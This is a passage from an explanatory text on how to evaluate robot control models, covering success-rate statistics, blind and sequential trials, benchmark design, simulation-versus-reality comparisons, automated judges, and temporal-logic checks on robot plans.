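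A success rate also depends on the tasks tested. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on real robots, using tasks that local evaluators made up. The robots succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% at tasks rated 9 or 10. A developer could report almost any rate between these two by choosing which tasks to include.

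### From a count to a range

If a robot succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts, its true success rate, meaning the share it would reach over endless similar attempts, is probably higher or lower than 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact binomial interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. Its lower end is the rate at which the robot would succeed 19 or more times in 20 only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would succeed 19 or fewer times only 2.5% of the time.

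With k successes in n attempts, the lower limit L and the upper limit U solve these equations:

sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × Lʲ × (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025

sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) × Uʲ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n attempts succeed. If every attempt succeeds, U is 1 and the first equation becomes Lⁿ = 0.025, so L is about 0.69 for ten attempts. If no attempt succeeds, L is 0. Over many experiments, intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

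| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |
| 2 of 20 | 1% to 32% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 7% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |

A robot with a perfect record over ten attempts may therefore still fail three times in ten. Astra's 50 failures at the tube task show that its success rate in such scenes is probably below about 7%, not that it can never do the task.

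A more familiar shortcut takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. For 19 successes in 20 trials, it gives a range of 85% to 105%, and for ten in ten, it gives a range of zero width. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends the exact interval or the Wilson interval for rates near 0 or 1.

Robotics papers often run too few trials to estimate a success rate precisely. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark paper, ran ten episodes of each task. It puts the margin of error for a single task at about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about single tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, also gives about 100 real attempts as the number needed for a margin of ten points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so a margin of five points takes nearly 400.

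### Comparing two counts

In Robocurve's bottle test, the robot succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and 10 of 10 with the modified ones. The two intervals overlap, since 5 of 10 fits true rates from 19% to 81%, but intervals can overlap even when chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Fisher's exact test checks the difference directly.

The robot failed five times in 20 attempts. If the controls made no difference, those five failures were equally likely to fall on any of the 20 attempts. There are 15,504 ways to place them. In 252 of these, all five fall in the original group, and in another 252 they all fall in the modified group, which would be just as uneven. The chance of such a split is therefore:

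(252 + 252) ÷ 15,504 ≈ 0.03

This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is below 0.05. With one more success using the original controls, the difference would not have been significant, because 6 of 10 against 10 of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.09.

Fisher's test is for two independent sets of attempts. If each attempt in one set is paired with an attempt in the other that starts from the same scene, as in the comparison of English and Yoruba commands, McNemar's test is better.

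### 299 trials without a failure

Suppose a hospital wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. A robot that fails exactly 1% of the time gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. The hospital needs enough trials to make such a lucky run no more than 5% likely:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. If the robot fails once, the total rises to 473. For other small failure rates, three divided by the rate is a good estimate of how many trials without a failure are needed. Ruling out 10% takes 29, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

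These numbers are hard to reach with slow planners. Huang, Wang and colleagues measured 32.5 minutes per task for Astra, so 299 trials would take almost a week of continuous running. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. A robot that does 20 chores a day would then fail about once every five days, which is tolerable if it drops a sponge but not if it spills boiling water.

### Choosing the best result

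This arithmetic assumes that the tester reports every trial, and videos usually don't show every trial. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of occurring at least once in 50 attempts, and a video of that one success will look just like a video of a robot that always succeeds.

A run of successes can mislead in the same way. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has an 11% chance of succeeding in all of its next ten attempts. But it has a 49% chance of succeeding ten times in a row somewhere within 30 attempts, and a developer who reports only that run can claim ten out of ten.

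Trying many prompts creates the same problem, often without any intention to mislead. If a developer tests 20 prompt changes that have no effect, each separately at the 5% level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to make a difference. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Rewording instructions, as Physical Intelligence did with its air fryer, is a normal part of building a robot, but the developer should choose the wording on one set of scenes and measure success on another.

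The simplest protection is to fix the test before the first trial by writing down the prompt, the scenes, the number of trials, the definition of success and how to treat trials that somebody has to stop. RoboDojo's official protocol sets the number of trials at 50 episodes per task, and Zhang and colleagues followed it for Astra in simulation.

How a study scores cancelled trials can matter a lot. Nguyen and colleagues ended one policy's microwave test after nine of 25 trials for safety reasons and scored the other 16 as failures. That is a reasonable penalty for a dangerous robot, but it makes the evidence for a low success rate look stronger than it is. Nine failures in nine attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 34%, whereas 25 failures in 25 attempts would limit it to 14%.

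### Stopping early

Running a fixed number of trials wastes time when one robot is obviously better. But Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that it is p-hacking to keep checking the results and adding trials until the difference is significant. Each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. In their simulations, an ordinary test produced too many false positives when they reran it after each new result. With no limit on the number of trials, a tester would eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical robots.

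Their method, STEP, is a sequential test, which accounts for these repeated looks. The tester first sets a maximum number of trials and a total risk of a false positive, such as 5%. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the possible stopping points. For each point, software calculates beforehand which pairs of success counts would be so unlikely if the robots were equally good that the tester can stop there without exceeding the risk. After each pair of trials, the tester looks up the current counts to decide whether to stop. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

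In one test of a two-armed robot folding a towel, an early version of its policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP needed 19 trials of each version to tell them apart when the maximum was 50, and 23 when the maximum was 500.

Smaller differences take far more trials to detect. Another robot put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 trials, and in 59% when distracting objects were more common. STEP reached no decision, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that if those were the true rates, a tester would need a budget of 500 trials per condition.

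### Fifty trials from five scenes

The 50 towel trials started from only five arrangements, each repeated ten times. If success depends mostly on the arrangement, the repeats add little information about new ones. Statisticians estimate how much they add with the correlation, ρ, between results from the same scene. For n trials in all and m trials per scene:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

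With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 trials provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. If the arrangement fully determines the outcome, they provide only as much as five. Repeats can support a claim about those five arrangements alone, but a claim about an untaught capability nearly always extends to new scenes. For claims about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* advises counting objects rather than attempts, so uncovering the same bowl 50 times counts as evidence about one object.

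Trials can also affect one another. *Physical AI* mentions shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as possible causes. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, the robot does one job after another without a reset, so a part left in the wrong place may spoil the next job too. The paper therefore recommends treating each whole run as one observation, or accounting for dependence between its jobs. Sequential tests need the same correction, because their guarantees also assume independent trials.

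### Blind trials at Toyota Research Institute

A grader who hopes the new system will win may judge unclear trials in its favour or set out its objects a little more neatly. The Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) designed a large experiment to prevent this, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The experiment tested whether a large behaviour model (LBM), which is a motor policy trained on many tasks, does better after extra training on one task than a policy trained on that task alone.

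For each starting scene, the software ran all the policies in random order, and the operator didn't know which one was in control. Before every trial, the operator matched the objects to a picture laid over the camera image. The team ran 50 real trials per task, policy and condition, for a total of 1,800.

Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 recordings, including some from earlier rounds. They found discrepancies in 2.31% of the success results and 6.25% of the answers to more detailed questions. Even careful graders can therefore make mistakes more often than a very reliable robot does. At the 2.31% rate, about seven of 299 trials would have doubtful results, enough to undermine a claim that the robot fails less than 1% of the time.

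Across all tasks combined, the LBMs with extra training did better than the single-task policies. But on five long real-world tasks that were new to the LBMs, success rates differed significantly on only two, even with 50 trials per policy. The team warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". *Physical AI* cites an audit of LIBERO results that found many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

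### Partial credit

When the Toyota team gave credit for each completed stage of a task instead of counting only full successes, four of the five long tasks showed a significant difference, up from two. A success rate counts a robot that cores an apple and drops the knife as a failure, just like a robot that never moves.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test for such scores. It keeps a running measure of the evidence that the new robot is better, starting at 1. After each pair of trials, the software updates it:

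new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (new robot's score − old robot's score))

The scores run from 0 to 1. The software sets ξ, also between 0 and 1, for each pair using only earlier results. If the new robot is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the tester can stop at 20 and conclude that the new robot is better. If ξ stays at 0.5 and the new robot scores 1 every time while the old one scores 0, the evidence passes 20 after eight pairs, since 1.5⁸ is about 26.

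The researchers applied the method to Toyota's results on the five long tasks. The original plan used 500 real trials. STEP, which uses only success or failure, would have needed 376, and the new test would have needed 286. The Toyota team had set the scoring rules before the trials. This matters because a developer who writes them afterwards can give points for whatever the favoured robot did.

Readers can easily mistake a partial score for a success rate, so a developer should report both. In one of the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a policy nearly closed a laptop lid in 24 of 25 trials but finished the task in only seven. Five policies for a humanoid robot averaged between 13.3% and 23.2% progress, and none ever completed a task. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, Astra scored 12.65 out of 100 with partial credit and succeeded in 4% of trials.

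### Rankings from many places

A careful test in one laboratory still reflects that laboratory's tables, lighting and choice of tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread testing over seven universities. An evaluator sets up any scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other without knowing which they are. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress and records which one did better. Evaluators sometimes gave two policies the same score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more confidently.

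Software turns these preferences into a ranking. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, each policy has an ability, θ, and the difference between two abilities determines how often one policy should win:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

Atreya and colleagues got better rankings from a version that also accounts for task difficulty. To check the rankings, they had evaluators run all seven policies on the task from each of the 612 comparisons, a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the paired comparisons agreed with this full ranking better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full ranking uses the same tasks and includes the paired runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also criticises RoboArena for not reporting confidence intervals or the number of trials for each policy.

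Nguyen and colleagues used a similar blind procedure for 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, then measured the stability of their ranking. Random samples of 1,123 comparisons put pairs of models in the same order as the full data 90% of the time on average. Reaching 95% agreement took 4,755 comparisons, but a sample that large contains most of the full data. Splitting the sites into two halves is a stricter check. For two of the robots, the halves agreed on about 85% of pairs. For the SO-101, a cheap single arm, they agreed on only 59%, where chance would give 50%.

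Even a stable ranking doesn't show how often a system succeeds. MolmoAct2 had the best estimated score among the five VLAs in all six task categories, yet it completed only 6% to 13% of its attempts. No system in the study, including Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category.

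## Building tests that provoke the behaviour

To test for an untaught behaviour, testers have to build a scene in which the usual action fails or does harm, and decide beforehand which responses will count as success. A thousand trials with open bowls, for example, would not show whether a robot removes a cover when there is one. Testers also need control scenes in which the untaught behaviour would be wrong, such as a bowl that should stay covered.

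Test scenes need to be hard, but they also need to show why a robot failed. If a robot has to notice a cover and then peel it off with a precise grip, a failure could mean that it didn't think to remove the cover or that it couldn't grip it. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calls this problem a diagnostic gap. A single success rate can't show whether the robot failed because of an object's colour, the wording of the instruction or a shifted camera.

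### What RoboDojo holds out

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts its 42 simulated tasks into five groups by their main difficulty. The scores are from July 2026, before general models joined the leaderboard. The human experts steered the simulated robot with virtual-reality equipment.

| Group | Tasks | Main difficulty | Best trained policy | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | New backgrounds, lighting and objects, with up to 25 pieces of clutter | 9.3% | 87.8% |
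| Memory | 6 | Acting on something that is no longer in view | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Long tasks | 8 | Many steps that depend on each other | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Precision | 8 | Tight fits and small tolerances | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Open | 8 | Goals that never appear in the training demonstrations | 1.7% | 79.8% |

The training set contains 100 demonstrations of each task in the first four groups and none of the Open tasks. Each Open task requires skills from the demonstrations, applied to a new goal. For example, many demonstrations include grasping, but none shows the particular pick-ups that one Open task requires. The Open tasks are therefore close to a direct test of untaught capability for a policy trained on this data. The experts scored 79.8%, so the policies' near-zero scores are not due to infeasible tasks.

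The Open label is less informative for a general model. GPT-6 Astra received no RoboDojo demonstrations for any group of tasks, so its 31% on the Open tasks shows that it copes well with unusual instructions, but doesn't show that OpenAI kept such tasks out of its training.

The choice of task groups also affects which model ranks first. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* argues that Astra's brief first place depended heavily on how many tasks rewarded "book smarts". RoboDojo's overall score is the average of the scores for its five groups. Without the Open group, the VLA DM0.5 would have beaten Astra by 23.7% to 20.4%.

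In the Generalisation group, half of each policy's trials use standard scenes and half use randomised ones. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the best score on the standard scenes, 22.0 out of 100, but scored only 1.6 on the randomised ones. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training in spatial understanding, fell from 21.3 to 7.0. The randomised scenes change the background, lighting, clutter and target objects together, so the drops show that the policies are fragile but not which changes are responsible.

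RoboDojo publishes its test layouts, so other laboratories can repeat the test, but developers can also tune their policies to those layouts. Chen and colleagues therefore also run official entries on hidden layouts to check the results.

### Changing one thing in a familiar task

A tester can learn more about the cause of a failure by altering one part of a task the robot already does well. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) does this with the LIBERO household tasks. It argues that scores above 90% on the original tasks largely reflect memorisation of fixed mappings from the training set. The benchmark has four kinds of alteration. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the benchmark's official protocol as running each kind 20 times on every task.

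Suppose a policy has memorised one path to a bowl and one path from there to a plate. The alterations would affect it differently:

| Alteration | Example for "put the bowl on the plate" | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The bowl looks different | Success, if the shape is similar |
| Position | The bowl starts somewhere else | Failure, because the gripper goes to the old place |
| Semantic | "Set the bowl down on top of the plate" | Success, because the policy barely uses the words |
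| Task | "Put the bowl on the stove" | Failure, because the bowl ends up on the plate |

If this policy scored 90%, 0%, 90% and 0%, the separate scores would show that it has almost no ability to generalise, but the average of 45% would suggest a moderate one.

In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, by contrast, Astra scored above 95% on the LIBERO benchmarks, including *LIBERO-PRO*, with notes from earlier practice and up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its notes for *LIBERO-PRO* were mostly written strategies, so it probably wasn't replaying a stored path. But Astra had explored the tasks beforehand, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to them on first sight. Scores this high also leave little room for the benchmark to separate strong general models.

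Disturbances can be tested in the same way. Huang, Wang and colleagues took RoboColiseum's instruction-following tasks and changed the lighting, camera position, image quality, wording or starting pose, one at a time. Damaged images did the most harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, they lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 0.77, Astra's by 0.32, Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.26 and Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.20. Moving the camera lowered Sol's score by only 0.10. Sol's overall robustness score of 70.4 out of 100 does not show that damaged images nearly disabled it.

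The image test combines dropped frames, a partly covered lens and several kinds of noise, so somebody would have to test each kind of damage separately to find out which one Sol can't handle. Each model also had only one run per case.

### Commands that drift

In a task called drift_detection, Berman and colleagues add a systematic error to a robot's commands without telling the model. The error accumulates as the simulated four-legged robot patrols four waypoints in a loop. Unlike a moved camera, the error isn't directly visible in the image, so the model has to infer the problem from what happens to the robot, as it does with the invisible walls in the same set of tasks.

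A model can complete the patrol without detecting a fault in the robot's turning. Suppose every 90-degree turn comes out as 93 degrees. Without correction, the robot's heading will be off by 12 degrees after four turns. A model that looks for the next waypoint after each turn will correct the error every time, but may never identify the fault. A model that has identified it would start commanding turns of about 87 degrees to prevent the error. The commands can therefore show whether the model is anticipating the error or only correcting it afterwards, even if it writes nothing about the fault.

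Berman and colleagues combine drift_detection with ten other navigation tasks into one score. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 out of 100, but the combined score can't show how often a model detected the drift. A fuller test would vary the size of the error and record when the model first adjusts. It would also include patrols with no fault, to count false alarms.

### New rooms, a fragile dish and a missing body

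Artificial Analysis's humanoid benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim, released in November 2026, has ten household and industrial tasks. The nine models can save notes from their practice runs, but the scored attempts use different room layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong gives the full scores, which include partial credit:

| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
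| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 |

A note such as "walk two metres and turn left" is useless once the furniture has moved, so a good score suggests that the model learned more general lessons from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and got full marks for the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor. All nine models got full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse, so this task does not affect their ranking.

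In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the robots a breakable dish and told the models that it was fragile. Seven of the nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke it at least once. The warning was not enough to prevent breakage, but a model is more likely to break a dish at least once if it has more attempts. Breakage rates would be more useful, along with runs in which nobody mentioned that the dish was fragile. If a model broke dishes just as often without the warning, it probably wasn't acting on the warning.

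Another benchmark from November, Robots' Last Exam, tests whole jobs such as preparing a drink, and changes the robot's body instead of the room. *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report from Kiến Thức, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of 16 jobs, Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one when they controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera. None of the nine models completed any jobs with a simulated two-armed robot that had normal limits on its movement.

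The five successes show that Fable 5.2 can sometimes plan and carry out an entire job when it can put a gripper anywhere, but the body may not have been the only obstacle to the other 11. Fable 5.2 also completed 46 of 80 separate subtasks that started from a prepared scene, so part of the difficulty is getting through many steps in a row without spoiling the later ones.

### Side effects and the running clock

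A robot can complete its task and leave a mess. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* includes a prototype benchmark set in a simulated one-bedroom apartment, where Astra controls a two-armed robot and gets requests such as making breakfast. While moving a book to tidy a desk, the robot knocked other things to the floor and pushed the monitor out of place. It also left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while putting away groceries.

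The refrigerator was closed again by the end, so a check of the final scene would have missed the problem. A check of only the book would not have detected the damage to the desk. A simulator can record every object that moves, and the scorer can compare those objects with the ones the task required the robot to move. Opening a refrigerator is a normal part of fetching milk, however, so the scorer also needs a record of how long the door stayed open.

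The eight minutes matter only if the simulation or the real world keeps running while the model thinks. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator between calls to the model, so their direct-control results are an upper bound on what the models could do in real time. Pausing makes little difference for an arm bolted down among stationary objects, but a humanoid that has to keep its balance would fall over while waiting for the model.

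The pauses can be very long. RoboDojo's standard step limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. In the apartment, the clock keeps running while Astra computes, and the robot continues its last command until a new one arrives. Astra watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, but the burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg was ready, and by then it had charred.

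| Simulator's clock | What a success supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stops while the model thinks | The model can choose suitable actions when delay has no cost | It hides slow responses |
| Advances by a set amount for each token generated | The model can decide within a given amount of output, and others can repeat the test | The delays don't match those of a real system |
| Runs continuously | The model, harness and hardware together are fast enough | Scores change with the hardware and how busy the servers are |

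A failure with a running clock can come from slow thinking or bad judgement. Running the same scene with the clock paused and with it running would help separate the two. If Astra saves the egg only when the clock is paused, speed is the problem. If it also leaves the refrigerator open when the clock is paused, faster computers won't fix that failure.

The score can also depend directly on time. In the prototype's illustrative rules for breakfast, egg on toast is worth 0.8 and the same with coffee is worth 1. A time factor stays at 1 for the first 15 minutes, when the resident has to leave, then falls steadily to zero at 30 minutes. If the meal's value is multiplied by this factor, egg on toast after 14 minutes scores 0.8 and the full breakfast after 24 minutes scores 0.4. These rules are a proposal, and the apartment runs are a handful of episodes with no success rates.

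### How well simulation predicts real robots

A simulator contains only the difficulties that somebody thought to include. *Understanding Robots* describes a robot from Fauna Robotics that could walk on almost any surface, but not on an unusually high-friction carpet. Fetch Robotics assumed in its warehouse simulation that people would go to the nearest robot. Real people often didn't, so the company's software performed very differently than in simulation.

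In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared simulation with reality more directly. They built 16 household tasks twice, once on a table with two real arms and once in a simulator. They measured the table, weighed the objects and adjusted the simulated friction until things slid as they did in real life. Astra then attempted each task three times in each setting.

| What the tasks require | Simulation | Real robot |
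|---|---|---|
| Choosing a grip and lining objects up (5 tasks) | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Controlling force as well, as in pulling out a drawer (7 tasks) | 10 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Changing grip or contact while controlling force, as in unscrewing a cap (4 tasks) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All tasks | 20 of 48 | 22 of 48 |

Ten tasks had the same number of successes in both settings, and the other six differed by one. This agreement is weaker evidence for the simulator than it seems, because Astra failed every attempt at seven of the ten matching tasks, and a simulator that made everything too hard would match on those too. Three failures in three attempts are also consistent with a true success rate of up to 71%.

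Sorting the tasks by their results with the real arms gives better evidence. In simulation, Astra succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts at the six tasks it always completed with the real arms, and in one of 24 attempts at the eight tasks it never completed with them. So this simulator was good at separating the tasks Astra could do from those it couldn't.

Some of the remaining differences come from how the tests were run. When the task was to line up a charger with a socket, people stopped the real attempts once the alignment looked adequate, while the simulator applied a fixed tolerance. In the one simulated failure, Astra kept refining the alignment until it ran out of calls, whereas the real trials had no preset limit on calls. Other differences were physical. Cables and wrist cameras got in the way when the real arms tried to pull a book from under another, and two nested cups toppled in one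 simulated trial but never in the real ones.

Yu and colleagues tested only Astra, so their results can't show whether the simulator would rank several models correctly. RoboDojo offers some evidence, because it tested ten trained policies both in simulation and on real robots. The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. π0.5 came first in both, but InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on real robots. Chen and colleagues caution that the real tasks were not copies of the simulated ones, so differences between the tasks partly explain the mismatch.

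Simulation is a reasonable way to find out which short tabletop tasks a model can do, if the simulator is carefully matched to the real equipment. There is much less reason to trust it for long household jobs. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* notes that nobody has yet shown that simulated results predict real ones for such jobs.

Tests on real robots are slow, which limits how many anyone can run. According to Understanding Robots, the start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials of Astra and Fable 5.1 on six robots. Simulation is better for searching many scenes for a behaviour, leaving real trials for the scenes where it appears.

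### Who decides that the robot succeeded

A simulator records the exact position of every object, but the rule that judges success from those records can still be wrong. In one task in Bench2Dex, a benchmark for robots with human-like hands, the robot is told to put three condiments in a box. The check also requires the soy sauce and vinegar bottles to stand upright, which the instruction doesn't mention. In BEHAVIOR, a set of simulated household activities, bacon that has reached the right temperature counts as cooked even after it burns.

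Such rules are a particular problem for untaught behaviour, because a robot may satisfy the request in a way the person who wrote the rule didn't foresee. Faulty physics can also cause scoring errors. If a drawer slides too easily in the simulator, a robot that couldn't open a real one appears to succeed.

People can recognise an unexpected solution, but they may be biased or unable to see the decisive detail. For RoboDojo's real trials, three evaluators score every recording separately without knowing which policy they are watching, and the final score is their average. Developers can see the videos and appeal. This reduces individual mistakes, but no evaluator can see what the camera doesn't show, such as whether a peg passes through a mug's handle.

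A model can judge thousands of recordings cheaply, but it makes far more errors. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* cites a finding that vision-language success detectors reach at most 60% balanced accuracy on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes that the judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects, so a judge that calls everything a success gets 50%.

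Such a judge can make a rare behaviour look common. Let s be the robot's true success rate, a the share of successes the judge accepts and b the share of failures it wrongly accepts. Then:

reported success rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

With a at 60% and b at 40%, balanced accuracy is 60%. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time would appear to succeed 41% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to do so 44% of the time. If people check a random sample of the recordings, a developer can estimate a and b and calculate s from the reported rate. But with a judge this weak, an error of two points in the reported rate shifts the estimate of s by ten points.

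A model that judges its own attempt may also repeat the mistake that caused the failure. In RoboColiseum, the benchmark determines the outcome whether or not the model has declared the task complete. A separate model can still be swayed by the first model's reasoning, so it is safer to give the judge only the images and the instruction.

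## Checking plans against rules, before and during execution

A robot will eventually meet a scene that no tester built, and its planner may respond in a way nobody thought to test. Developers can't list everything the planner might produce, but they can often state rules that must hold whatever it does, for example that the robot halts when somebody tells it to. Software can then check every plan against those rules before the robot moves, without having to determine whether the planned behaviour is new.

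### Two rules in temporal logic

Ordinary logic deals with statements such as "the robot is holding the sponge", which are either true or false. Temporal logic adds symbols for the order of events. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs. The most common version, linear temporal logic, treats time as a sequence of steps and has four main operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
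|---|---|
| G p | p holds at this step and every later one |
| F p | p holds at this step or some later one |
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| p U q | p holds at every step until q does, and q does hold eventually |

With an arrow for "if … then", the rule that a halt must always follow a stop command is:

G(stop command → X halt)

Here are two short sequences to check against it:

| Step | First sequence | Second sequence |
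|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up the sponge | Pick up the sponge |
| 2 | Drive to the sink, and the user says "stop" | Drive to the sink, and the user says "stop" |
| 3 | Halt | Put down the sponge |
| 4 | Halt | Halt |
| Result | Passes | Fails at step 3 |

The second robot stops one step too late. When software enforces this rule, the halt no longer depends on how the planner interprets the words, as it did when Inner Monologue's planner answered "please stop" with "done". If each step is a whole skill, the robot can drive on for 20 seconds and still satisfy the rule, so a stop rule should apply to individual motor commands.

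A second rule forbids the robot to pursue a substitute goal until the user confirms it. The obvious formula is (not pursuing a substitute) U (user confirms). However, U requires the confirmation to arrive eventually, so a robot that offers a Pepsi, hears "no" and stops would break the rule. Developers can use a weaker "until", written W, which drops this requirement:

(not pursuing a substitute) W (user confirms)

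Suppose the user asks for a Coke and there is none:

| Step | First sequence | Second sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look on the counter | Look on the counter |
| 2 | Offer a Pepsi | Offer a Pepsi |
| 3 | User says yes | Pick up the Pepsi |
| 4 | Pick up the Pepsi | User says yes |
| Result | Passes | Fails at step 3 |

The rule has a loophole, because a single "yes" satisfies it permanently. After the user accepts the Pepsi, the robot could replace an apple with an onion without asking. The developer needs to require a separate confirmation for each substitute.

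### From a plan to a counterexample

A person can check a four-step plan by eye, but a plan that reacts to a camera can unfold in a huge number of ways. Model checking searches all of them within a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) applies model checking to plans for a small wheeled robot and a quadcopter drone. In VASO, a skill is a reusable package that a language model writes and later revises. It contains a rule for what the robot should achieve, a template for plans, and code that connects sensor readings and commands to the terms in the rules.

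One of the wheeled robot's plans went through the process like this:

1. The planner writes a short program. The robot drives forward until it detects a person or an obstacle, then leaves the loop and stops.
2. The connecting code turns each moment into a symbolic state, a set of true-or-false labels such as "person observed" and "stopped". Three labels give 2³, or eight, possible states. The software also lists which state can follow which.
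3. A model checker called NuSMV receives these states and the rules. One rule is G(person observed → X stop). Another requires the robot to move at some point if the way is ever clear.
4. The checker looks for a sequence that breaks a rule and returns it as a counterexample. Here, a person is in view, the robot stops, the person leaves, and the robot never moves again. It has kept the first rule and broken the second.
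5. Software puts the failure into words and passes it to the language model, which revises the skill. After ten rounds, the new template has the robot stop while somebody is in view and drive on when the way is clear.

NuSMV can search for counterexamples by bounded model checking, which Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, describe. For sequences of k transitions, the software builds one large formula:

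s₀ is a permitted start ∧ s₀ → s₁ is permitted ∧ … ∧ sₖ₋₁ → sₖ is permitted ∧ the sequence breaks the rule

The symbol ∧ means "and". A solver then looks for a sequence of states that makes the whole formula true. Any such sequence is a counterexample, because it breaks the rule. If there are none, no sequence of that length breaks the rule, though a longer one might.

The drone example shows that the checker can find very small violations. The plan was to climb at one metre per second for ten seconds, but the rule required the drone to stay below ten metres. Halving the climbing speed fixed the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that a person could easily miss such a violation.

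The paper reports 97.2% compliance across 400 plans and 11 rules after the skills were revised, although other parts of it give about 95% and 96.6%. The score is the average share of rules that a plan satisfies. With five rules per plan, an average of 97.2% could mean that as many as 14% of plans break a rule. A developer can refuse to run any plan that fails the check, which makes these violations less serious. The score measures how well the revised plans follow the rules, but not how many violations the checker misses.

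Violations get past the checker when the connecting code is wrong. In one example from the paper, the drone must not exceed one metre per second, but the function that calculates its speed leaves out vertical movement. For a command of 0.8 north, 0.6 east and 0.5 upwards, the function returns √(0.8² + 0.6²), which is exactly 1, so the plan passes even though the true speed is about 1.12. A language model writes this code, and nothing verifies it. Yang and colleagues found that replacing handwritten code with generated code lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, but a rare mistake would barely change that average, even if it were dangerous.

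### Language models as judges

Some systems use temporal logic but leave the checking to a language model. In *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), a language model translates the task into a formula, and a conventional program checks the formula's syntax. The language model then reads each action in the plan alongside a few neighbouring ones and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or to add a missing action. No model checker compares the plan with the formula, so the result is the language model's judgement rather than a proof that the plan satisfies the formula.

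For "Heat water, add tea, serve", the translation in the paper is:

F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve)

This formula requires all three actions at some point but doesn't fix their order. A robot that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it.

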